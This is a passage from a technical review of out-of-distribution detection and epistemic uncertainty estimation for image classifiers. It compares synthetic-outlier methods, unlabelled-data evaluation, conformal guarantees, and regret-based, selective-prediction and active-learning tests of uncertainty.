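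Tuning on adversarial images relies on a more doubtful assumption. Mondal and colleagues argue that the perturbation moves an image into a region of low density, but a slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Tuning on such images therefore trains a detector to flag inputs that belong to one of the learned classes. A team that counts covariate shift as ID may not want this.

### Outliers from generative models

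A generative model can produce less obvious outliers. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network to make images that look like the training data but belong to none of its classes. To the generator's usual loss, which rewards realistic images, they added two terms:

λₚ · (visual distance from training images) − λₛ · (mutual information of an ensemble).

Minimising this loss favours images that look similar to the training data but make the ensemble disagree. To produce covariate shift, they reversed the signs of both terms to favour images that look different from the training data without causing disagreement. They then kept only the near-OOD images whose mutual information fell within a chosen range, such as 0.2 to 0.6 for CIFAR-10.

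The generated images were a harder test than the usual OOD datasets. With entropy as the score, the best of four vision transformers had an AUROC of 0.914 on ImageNet-O, a set of real OOD photographs, and 0.847 on the generated images. All four models ranked in the same order on both sets. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues therefore suggest that evaluation may not need a separate OOD dataset, provided the usual benchmarks reflect real use.

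The method also discards images on which the ensemble agrees, so the test cannot contain confident mistakes that all the networks share, such as dogs that every network would classify as trucks. If the detector's score is the mutual information of an ensemble, the test is partly circular, because it uses ensemble disagreement both to select the images and to detect them.

The generated images may still be useful for training. Outlier exposure on them raised a CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC from 0.795 to 0.844 when the OOD test data were real photographs from Tiny ImageNet. Outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 instead gave 0.831.

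More recent methods use diffusion models. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes the features of ID images near the boundary between two classes, pushes them across it, and turns the altered features into pictures. Training on these pictures gave an average FPR95 of 10.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 40.3% for the previous best method. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) starts from the ID photographs themselves. A language model that can read images lists what a photograph contains apart from its main object, and a diffusion model redraws the photograph from the list, guided by an OOD score.

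Both methods assume that the most useful outliers lie just outside the known classes. But a picture between a cat and a dog may be ambiguous rather than unfamiliar, so training on it could teach a classifier to flag difficult ID photographs. The generator also limits the variety of the outliers, as *GOOD* (2025), another diffusion method, acknowledges. And if the diffusion model was trained on a large outside collection of images, the method still relies on outside data.

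### Searching for outliers that a detector misses

An engineer can search for outliers that a particular detector accepts, instead of making them at random. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) started from pictures of house numbers and searched for the variations that detectors trained on CIFAR-10 scored as most familiar. One search moved, rotated and stretched the pictures, another changed their colours, and a third used an image generator trained on house numbers. The figures are AUROCs.

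| Detector | Original pictures | Moved or stretched | Recoloured | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| SNGP | 0.994 | 0.761 | 0.892 | 0.488 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |

The four detectors perform almost identically on the original pictures but very differently on the worst variations. CSI, which combines several scores based on features learned without labels, held up best.

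These figures describe worst cases and are not estimates of how often a detector will fail. All three searches need OOD pictures to start from, so they cannot help a team that has none. They are more useful to a team with a few OOD examples, since moving or recolouring a single picture gives many variations to search.

### Unlabelled inputs from deployment

Once a detector is running, it receives real OOD inputs, but nobody has marked which ones they are. *LoD* (2025), which uses such data for training, describes it as a mixture:

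deployment distribution = (1 − π) · ID distribution + π · OOD distribution,

where π is the unknown share of OOD inputs.

Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the mixture to estimate how well a detector works. They noticed that a detector's scores on mixed data usually form two humps, one for ID inputs and one for OOD inputs, and that the humps are further apart when detection is better. Their measure of this separation is called Gscore. In its most accurate version, they fit a normal distribution to the scores of ID validation images and sort the unlabelled inputs into two groups by how well their scores fit it. They then compute

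Gscore = (difference between the group means)² + (difference between the group standard deviations)².

A linear regression converts the Gscore into a predicted AUROC or FPR95. To train it, Zhang, Deng and Zheng mixed CIFAR-10 images with each of 150 OOD datasets, which gave them test sets with known AUROC and FPR95. On 50 other OOD datasets, the regression's typical error was 3.6 percentage points for AUROC and 3.5 for FPR95 when the detector used the largest class probability. Estimating the two metrics by treating every input with confidence above 0.9 as ID gave errors of 18 and 72 points.

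Gscore therefore removes the need for OOD labels at deployment, but it still requires OOD data. It assumes that the relationship learned from those 150 datasets also holds for the inputs a deployed system receives. It also works less well when one group is much larger than the other. Its correlation with actual performance stayed high for ratios between 1:10 and 10:1 but weakened towards 1:100 and 100:1, and in many applications OOD inputs are even rarer than that.

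No analysis of the scores can reveal OOD inputs that score exactly like ID ones. The mixture's scores then have the same distribution whatever π is, so a detector that misses every OOD input can't be distinguished from one that received none. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) notes more generally that any estimate of performance from unlabelled data alone requires assumptions.

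The rate of flagged inputs has a similar ambiguity. Suppose a detector flags 5% of ID inputs but 9% of deployment inputs. If c is the share of OOD inputs that it catches, then

0.09 = 0.05(1 − π) + cπ.

This increase could come from a perfect detector when 4.2% of inputs are OOD, or from one that catches only a quarter of OOD inputs when 20% of inputs are OOD. It shows that something has changed, but not how many OOD inputs the detector misses.

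### What in-distribution data can establish

An engineer can attach a guarantee to the false-alarm rate using ID data alone. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) ranks a new input's score among the scores of v validation inputs that played no part in training:

p = (1 + number of validation scores at least as high) / (v + 1).

If the engineer flags inputs with p at or below 0.05, the false-alarm rate will be at most 5% on average over possible validation sets. The rate can be higher for a particular set, and with 99 validation inputs there is a 5% chance that it exceeds 9%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a procedure for choosing a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below a target with a chosen probability. To be 95% sure of a rate below 5% with those 99 inputs, the engineer would have to flag only inputs with p at or below 0.02.

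These guarantees don't cover missed OOD inputs, and they apply only while ordinary inputs keep coming from the same distribution as the validation set.

An engineer can also check whether epistemic uncertainty falls as the training set grows, as Valdenegro-Toro says it should. The engineer retrains the model on increasing fractions of the data and measures its average uncertainty on the same held-out ID inputs each time.

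Some methods pass this test. *Conformalized Generative Bayesian Imaging* (2025) found the expected decrease when reconstructing medical CT scans. In the *JUCAL* (2026) experiments, epistemic uncertainty clearly fell, while estimated aleatoric uncertainty rose slightly on average instead of staying constant.

Other methods fail this test. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) retrained models on seven fractions of the data, from 1% to 100%, and found that epistemic uncertainty did not always decrease as the fraction grew. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* trained ensembles of ten networks on parts of CIFAR-10. With a thousand images or more, their epistemic uncertainty fell as images were added, as expected, but with fewer than a thousand it rose. Such a failure is a good reason to distrust the estimate, at least at the training set sizes where it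 occurs.

A model can pass without being able to detect OOD inputs. The regression through the origin would pass, yet its AUROC is 0 for OOD inputs that lie between its training points. Detection can also vary with training set size. Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings*, tested seven methods on clothing and CIFAR-10 images and found that their OOD detection depended strongly on how much training data they had. A team therefore cannot assume that detection works equally well at every training set size.

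### A team with only in-distribution data

Suppose a recycling company has 20,000 labelled photographs of 12 kinds of waste from three plants. It wants to detect objects that its classifier wasn't trained to recognize, but has no photographs of them.

The team first sets aside 1,999 photographs to control the false alarm rate. To be 95% sure that this rate is below 5%, it flags inputs with p at or below about 0.042.

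To choose a detector, the team withholds two kinds of waste at a time and retrains. It tunes on some withheld kinds and tests on others. If the detector catches 70% of one kind but 35% of another, the team should report both figures and name the kinds, because nobody knows which kind the real foreign objects will resemble. If retraining isn't practical, the simplest option that *MetaOOD* (2024) mentions is to use a popular detector, such as the largest class probability, without comparing detectors first.

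The team can also leave out one plant at a time. A bottle from a new plant should still be labeled "bottle", so this split measures accuracy and false alarms under covariate shift, not missed objects. Black frames and noise are a quick test for a broken camera. The team reports that result separately because averaging it with the results on the withheld kinds would hide failures on either.

None of this gives a detection rate for real foreign objects. The team can estimate that rate after deployment, once staff have labelled real OOD data. Suppose the detector flags 900 of the first 10,000 photographs, and staff find foreign objects in 450 of them. They also check a random 300 of the 9,100 accepted photographs and find foreign objects in 6, which suggests that the detector missed about 182 in total. The estimated detection rate is 450/632, or 71%. Because staff checked only 300 accepted photographs,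 the 95% interval is wide, from about 54% to 84%.

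## Does success at out-of-distribution detection show that epistemic uncertainty is good?

The recycling company needs a detector that catches foreign objects, and it has no reason to care what the detector's score means. Researchers who use OOD detection to judge uncertainty estimates go further and conclude that a score that separates OOD inputs from ID ones is a good estimate of what the model doesn't know.

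### The case for the test

Nobody can label a photograph with the correct amount of epistemic uncertainty, but there is little doubt that a network trained to tell cats from dogs should be more uncertain about aeroplanes than about cats. The test is also easy to set up, since the only label each image needs is the dataset it came from.

Hofman and colleagues set out this reasoning in *probly* and applied the test to more than twenty methods. They used a ResNet-50 with ImageNet as the ID data, SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD data, and iNaturalist and Textures as far-OOD data.

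The benchmark includes two families of methods that differ from ordinary ensembles. Credal methods output a set of possible class probabilities, such as "between 0.6 and 0.9 for cat", and a wider set means higher epistemic uncertainty. Evidential methods train one network to output a distribution over class probabilities, as Prior Networks do. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three runs.

| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
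|---|---|---|
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Posterior Network (evidential) | 0.547 | 0.564 |

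Credal methods came first in both columns. The two in the table build their sets from several trained networks, so they have much in common with deep ensembles. A credal method that needs less compute scored only 0.644 and 0.678, so being credal does not guarantee a high score. Both evidential methods did worse than a single ordinary network. Hofman and colleagues count this as further evidence that evidential methods represent epistemic uncertainty badly, but it supports that conclusion only if OOD detection is a valid test of epistemic uncertainty.

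Temperature scaling was slightly better than the deep ensemble at detecting near-OOD data, which is a reason to doubt that success at OOD detection shows good epistemic uncertainty. Temperature scaling divides a trained classifier's raw outputs by one constant to make its probabilities more realistic. It makes a single prediction per input, so it has no way to represent epistemic uncertainty.

### Why mutual information does well

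The choice of uncertainty measure affects detection too, even when the networks stay the same. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2026) derives a measure of epistemic uncertainty from each of several loss functions. Each measure is the extra loss that an ensemble's averaged prediction would have if a given network were right, averaged over all the networks in the ensemble.

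With log loss, the result is mutual information. With the Brier score, it is the average squared distance between the individual predictions and their mean. With zero–one loss, which counts only whether the top class is correct, it is positive only if at least one network's top class differs from the ensemble's.

Suppose one network gives a 0.9 probability that a photograph shows a cat, and another gives 0.6. The mutual information is 0.063 nats and the Brier version is 0.045, but the zero–one version is 0 because both networks predict "cat".

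In Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier's experiments with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, mutual information, the log-loss version of epistemic uncertainty, gave the highest AUROC for deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation on all three OOD datasets. For a deep ensemble with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the AUROC was 0.860 with mutual information, 0.852 with the Brier version and 0.762 with the zero–one version. They suggest that log loss helps because it penalizes overconfident predictions. The zero–one version ignores differences in confidence, so it discards much of the disagreement that could reveal an unfamiliar input.

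A similar comparison in *probly* gave AUROCs of 0.901, 0.893 and 0.799. Changing the measure from mutual information to the zero–one version lowered a deep ensemble's AUROC by about 0.1, which is more than the gap between the ensemble and most of the other methods on that dataset. A poor AUROC may therefore be due to the measure, even if the networks disagree on the right inputs.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier also warn against drawing strong conclusions from mutual information's success. The AUROC depends on the kind of shift in the test as well as on the uncertainty measure, so a different measure could score higher on another set of OOD inputs.

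### Familiar inputs can still be poorly understood

Whether an input is OOD depends on where it came from, while epistemic uncertainty concerns the model's prediction for it. The best possible OOD score is a ratio of two input densities, which does not depend on the network's predictions. Epistemic uncertainty can be high for an ID input, such as a dog of a breed that appears only twice in the training set. It can also be justifiably low for an OOD input, as it was for the periodic Gaussian process far outside its training range.

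Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, reject OOD detection as a test of their own method because the epistemic uncertainty they want to measure comes from labels that leave several answers open. If 70% of annotators call an image a cat, their method accepts any class probabilities that give "cat" at least 0.7. It then trains one output layer for the worst of these possibilities and another for the best, and uses the gap between the two predictions as the uncertainty score. People may disagree about an ordinary photograph and agree about a strange one, so there is no reason to expect a larger gap on OOD inputs.

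They ran OOD tests anyway, and the results fit their argument. Their classifier and a deep ensemble both reached 87.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images. When each could reject its most uncertain predictions, the ensemble's average accuracy on the rest was 96.9%, and their classifier's was 97.1% or 96.6%, depending on how they measured the gap. But with house numbers as the OOD data, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.981 and their classifier's was only 0.840.

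Their objection is convincing for uncertainty that comes from imprecise labels. It is weaker for a deep ensemble, whose networks disagree mainly because the training data doesn't fully determine their predictions. This can happen wherever there are few training inputs, which is often the case around OOD inputs.

### Measuring the error that knowledge would remove

Paplhám and colleagues test epistemic uncertainty against something closer to its definition. Their target is regret, the error of a predictor at an input beyond that of the best possible predictor. If p holds the true class probabilities and q the predicted ones, the regret under log loss is

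Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y)).

Ordinary datasets have only one label per image, which isn't enough to compute regret. Suppose the only label for a blurry photograph is "cat". A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, while one that gives it 0.7 has a loss of 0.357, so the first looks better. But if fifty people label the photograph and 35 say "cat", the best estimate of the true probability is 0.7. The second network's regret is then zero, and the first's is 0.154 nats.

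Regret is a natural target because mutual information is an estimate of it. In a Bayesian model, mutual information equals the regret under log loss averaged over everything the model considers possible. The animal shelter's model predicts 0.5 for an iguana and has a mutual information of 0.193 nats. If the true rate is 0.5, the actual regret is 0, and if it is 0.9, the regret is 0.368. The average regret over all rates from 0 to 1 is 0.193, the same as the mutual information.

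The example also shows that a model can be right by luck about an input it has learned little about, so even a perfectly accurate estimate of epistemic uncertainty would rank some inputs in the wrong order.

To score a method, Paplhám and colleagues accept the inputs with the lowest epistemic uncertainty and compute their average regret. They do this for every share of accepted inputs, average the results, and rescale so that a perfect ordering scores 0 and a random one scores 1. For example, if four inputs have regrets of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6, a method that accepts the input with regret 0.6 before the one with 0.2, but otherwise orders them correctly, scores 0.25. Each method also changes the network's predictions, so without the rescaling a more accurate network could score better despite a poor uncertainty estimate.

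### Fourteen methods under both tests

The experiments cover fourteen methods. Some draw many predictions from one trained model: Monte Carlo dropout at two dropout rates, DropConnect (which drops weights instead of activations), a Laplace approximation, a Bayesian neural network, and SWAG, which samples networks based on snapshots from the end of training. The others are deep ensembles, two kinds of ensemble that need less compute, the single-pass methods SNGP and DDU, and three evidential methods.

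Paplhám and colleagues compared them on three sources of repeated labels:

- CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. CIFAR-100 was the near-OOD set, and the far-OOD sets were digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.
- DCIC is a suite of eight real-world datasets, including microscope images, plankton and trees. For each dataset, the others in the suite supplied the OOD images.
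- APPA-REAL has photographs of faces with several people's guesses of each person's age. The near-OOD set contained the faces of drawings, dolls and animals, and the far-OOD sets were ImageNet and Places365.

They ranked the methods by regret and by performance on each of three other tasks, then computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

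| Labels | Near-OOD detection | Far-OOD detection | Active learning | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| DCIC, median | – | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.64 | 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.92 |

On CIFAR-10H, a method's rank at OOD detection is almost unrelated to its rank by regret. Random variation between training runs can't explain this, because regret rankings from different runs correlated at 0.93. The DCIC median leaves out three datasets whose regret rankings were unstable. In the other five, the correlation between the OOD detection and regret rankings ranged from −0.05 to 0.52.

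On CIFAR-10H, the deep ensemble ranked first of fourteen methods at near-OOD detection but eighth by regret, while SWAG ranked eleventh at detection and second by regret. Even the small positive correlations depend on one evidential method, NatPN, which came last in both rankings. Without NatPN, the correlations would be −0.03 for near-OOD data and −0.20 for far-OOD data.

However, fourteen methods are a small sample. If they represented a wider population of methods, a 95% interval around the correlation of 0.18 would run from roughly −0.4 to 0.65. Agreement was also clearly higher on APPA-REAL. There is therefore stronger evidence that good detection doesn't guarantee a good regret ranking than that the two are unrelated in general.

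### How far to trust the regret ranking

The regret ranking changes with the loss function. On CIFAR-10H, its correlation with near-OOD detection rises from 0.18 under log loss to 0.34 under the Brier score and 0.53 under zero–one loss. For far-OOD detection, it rises from 0.04 to 0.22 and 0.34. The correlations between regret rankings under different losses are only 0.25 to 0.44, so these rankings agree with each other little more than with OOD detection.

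When methods were ranked by regret, an evidential network came first under log loss but thirteenth under the Brier score, for which Paplhám and colleagues also used a different uncertainty measure. Its first place conflicts with the poor results of evidential methods in OOD detection on ImageNet. Although the network was good at identifying its worst predictions under log loss, its predictions were poor, with the largest regret of all fourteen methods before rescaling.

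The regret test on CIFAR-10H also provides little evidence that the epistemic estimates in particular are good. For all of the fourteen methods except DDU, the aleatoric estimate ranked the images by regret slightly or much better than the epistemic estimate did. This is partly because networks trained on CIFAR-10 tend to make their largest avoidable errors on images that people also find ambiguous, so a measure of ambiguity can identify high-regret images without measuring ignorance.

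Paplhám and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The annotators' answers only approximate the true probabilities. With fifty labels, an estimate of a true probability of 0.7 has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Their measure of regret also includes errors due to a network's design or training procedure, which more data might not remove. They used one architecture per dataset, with five training runs for APPA-REAL and three for each of the others.

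Regret falls with more data, as epistemic uncertainty should. In active-learning runs with randomly chosen labels, average regret on CIFAR-10H fell from 2.19 nats with 2,000 training labels to 0.59 with 10,000.

A more important limit for the comparison with OOD detection is that the test measured regret only on ID images, so it can't show whether a cat-dog network would be confident about an aeroplane. Regret isn't even defined for an aeroplane, because neither label is correct.

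### Selective prediction

The other two common tests of uncertainty, selective prediction and active learning, do not need OOD data. In selective prediction, the model abstains on its most uncertain inputs. This test needs only one label per input, so any ordinary test set works.

The ideal score for selective prediction is the expected loss at each input, which includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues use two photographs to illustrate how expected loss differs from regret. In the first, cat and dog are equally likely, and the network predicts that. Its expected loss is 0.69 nats, but its regret is 0. The second is certainly a cat, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, so its expected loss and regret are both 0.60 nats. A selective predictor should reject the first photograph before the second, while a test based on regret should do the reverse.

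Despite this difference, selective prediction ranked the methods much as regret did, with a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10H. This agreement depends on the data, so selective prediction may not be a good substitute for regret on other datasets. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69% of the networks' total expected loss, so inputs with a high loss usually had a high regret too.

On DCIC, Paplhám and colleagues weakened that link by training on all the annotators' answers instead of one label per image. The median share of the loss due to regret fell from 59% to 37%. On one of the tree datasets, the correlation between the two rankings then dropped to 0.25, although the regret ranking was stable. As a model gets closer to the best possible predictor, selective prediction becomes mostly a test of aleatoric uncertainty.

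They also proved that if a system must keep both its average loss and its average regret below set limits while answering as many inputs as possible, the best score is a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties, with at least as much weight on the epistemic part. Current methods gain little from combining their estimates of the two. On CIFAR-10H, a method's best weighted sum came only 6% closer to the ideal than its best single score, at the median.

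### Active learning

Active learning seems to be a better test of epistemic uncertainty than out-of-distribution detection, because a model does well by choosing to label the examples it can learn from. Researchers usually report the model's average test accuracy over repeated rounds of labelling and retraining.

In *probly*, the evidence for using epistemic uncertainty to select images for labelling was weak. Hofman and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and added 1,000 in each of nine rounds. A deep ensemble with images selected by mutual information averaged 84.3%, compared with 79.4% for a single network with random images. But most of this advantage came from the ensemble being a better classifier. Even with random images, the ensemble did as well as a single network with images selected because its two most likely classes had similar probabilities.

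On a synthetic dataset of numerical features, a deep ensemble averaged 78.3% when it chose examples by epistemic uncertainty and 85.7% when it chose them by total uncertainty. A single network given random examples reached 87.5%, so choosing by epistemic uncertainty did worse than choosing at random.

When Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier used Monte Carlo dropout on small image datasets, choosing images to label by the zero–one measure of epistemic uncertainty required the fewest labels, even though that measure did worst at OOD detection. It selects images on which the networks disagree about the class, and labelling those images would often change a prediction.

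Even a perfect estimate of regret can be a poor guide to which images to label. Paplhám and colleagues could test this on DCIC because they knew the annotators' answers for every candidate image. With one label per training image, choosing the images with the highest true regret gave a median result 4.0% worse than random choice. On APPA-REAL, choosing by true regret was better than random, but ordinary scores such as entropy generally did better still. A label is valuable if it improves predictions across the whole distribution, and the label for one bizarre photograph that the network gets badly wrong may not help it with any other.

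Success at active learning also reflects good predictions more than good uncertainty estimates. Paplhám and colleagues compared 31 runs that trained the same kind of network and differed only in how they chose images. Under log loss, a run's result correlated at 0.76 with how low its networks' regret was, but at only 0.17 with how well their epistemic uncertainty ordered that regret.

### Should researchers keep the test?

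A good AUROC doesn't prove that a model's epistemic uncertainty is good. Temperature scaling can match an ensemble at near-OOD detection without representing epistemic uncertainty, and the best detector on CIFAR-10H was only average at finding its own avoidable errors. Nor does a bad AUROC prove that the uncertainty is bad, because a model's confidence outside its training data may be justified.

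Dropping the test would leave some failures undetected, though. Researchers usually measure regret and selective prediction on inputs from the training distribution, so a method could do well on both and still label every dog a truck with full confidence. OOD detection is the only one of the four tasks that would expose this, and a team whose system will encounter unfamiliar objects needs to know whether it fails this way.

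It is therefore better to use OOD detection only to test detection, and to choose other tests according to how the uncertainty will be used. Paplhám and colleagues reach much the same view, as do Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier. A clinic that wants doctors to review doubtful diagnoses should test selective prediction on its own patients. If it wants to know which errors a better model could avoid, it needs several doctors' opinions on each image. Collecting these can be expensive. CIFAR-10H, for example, took 511,400 labels from 2,571 people.

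The choice of test can change which method a team should use. On ImageNet, the Laplace approximation had a far-OOD AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.779 for a single network, but its average accuracy in selective prediction was lower, at 91.6% compared with 92.7%. The deep ensemble beat the single network on both tasks, with a far-OOD AUROC of 0.820 and an average accuracy of 93.5%, but it took about eight times as long to train.
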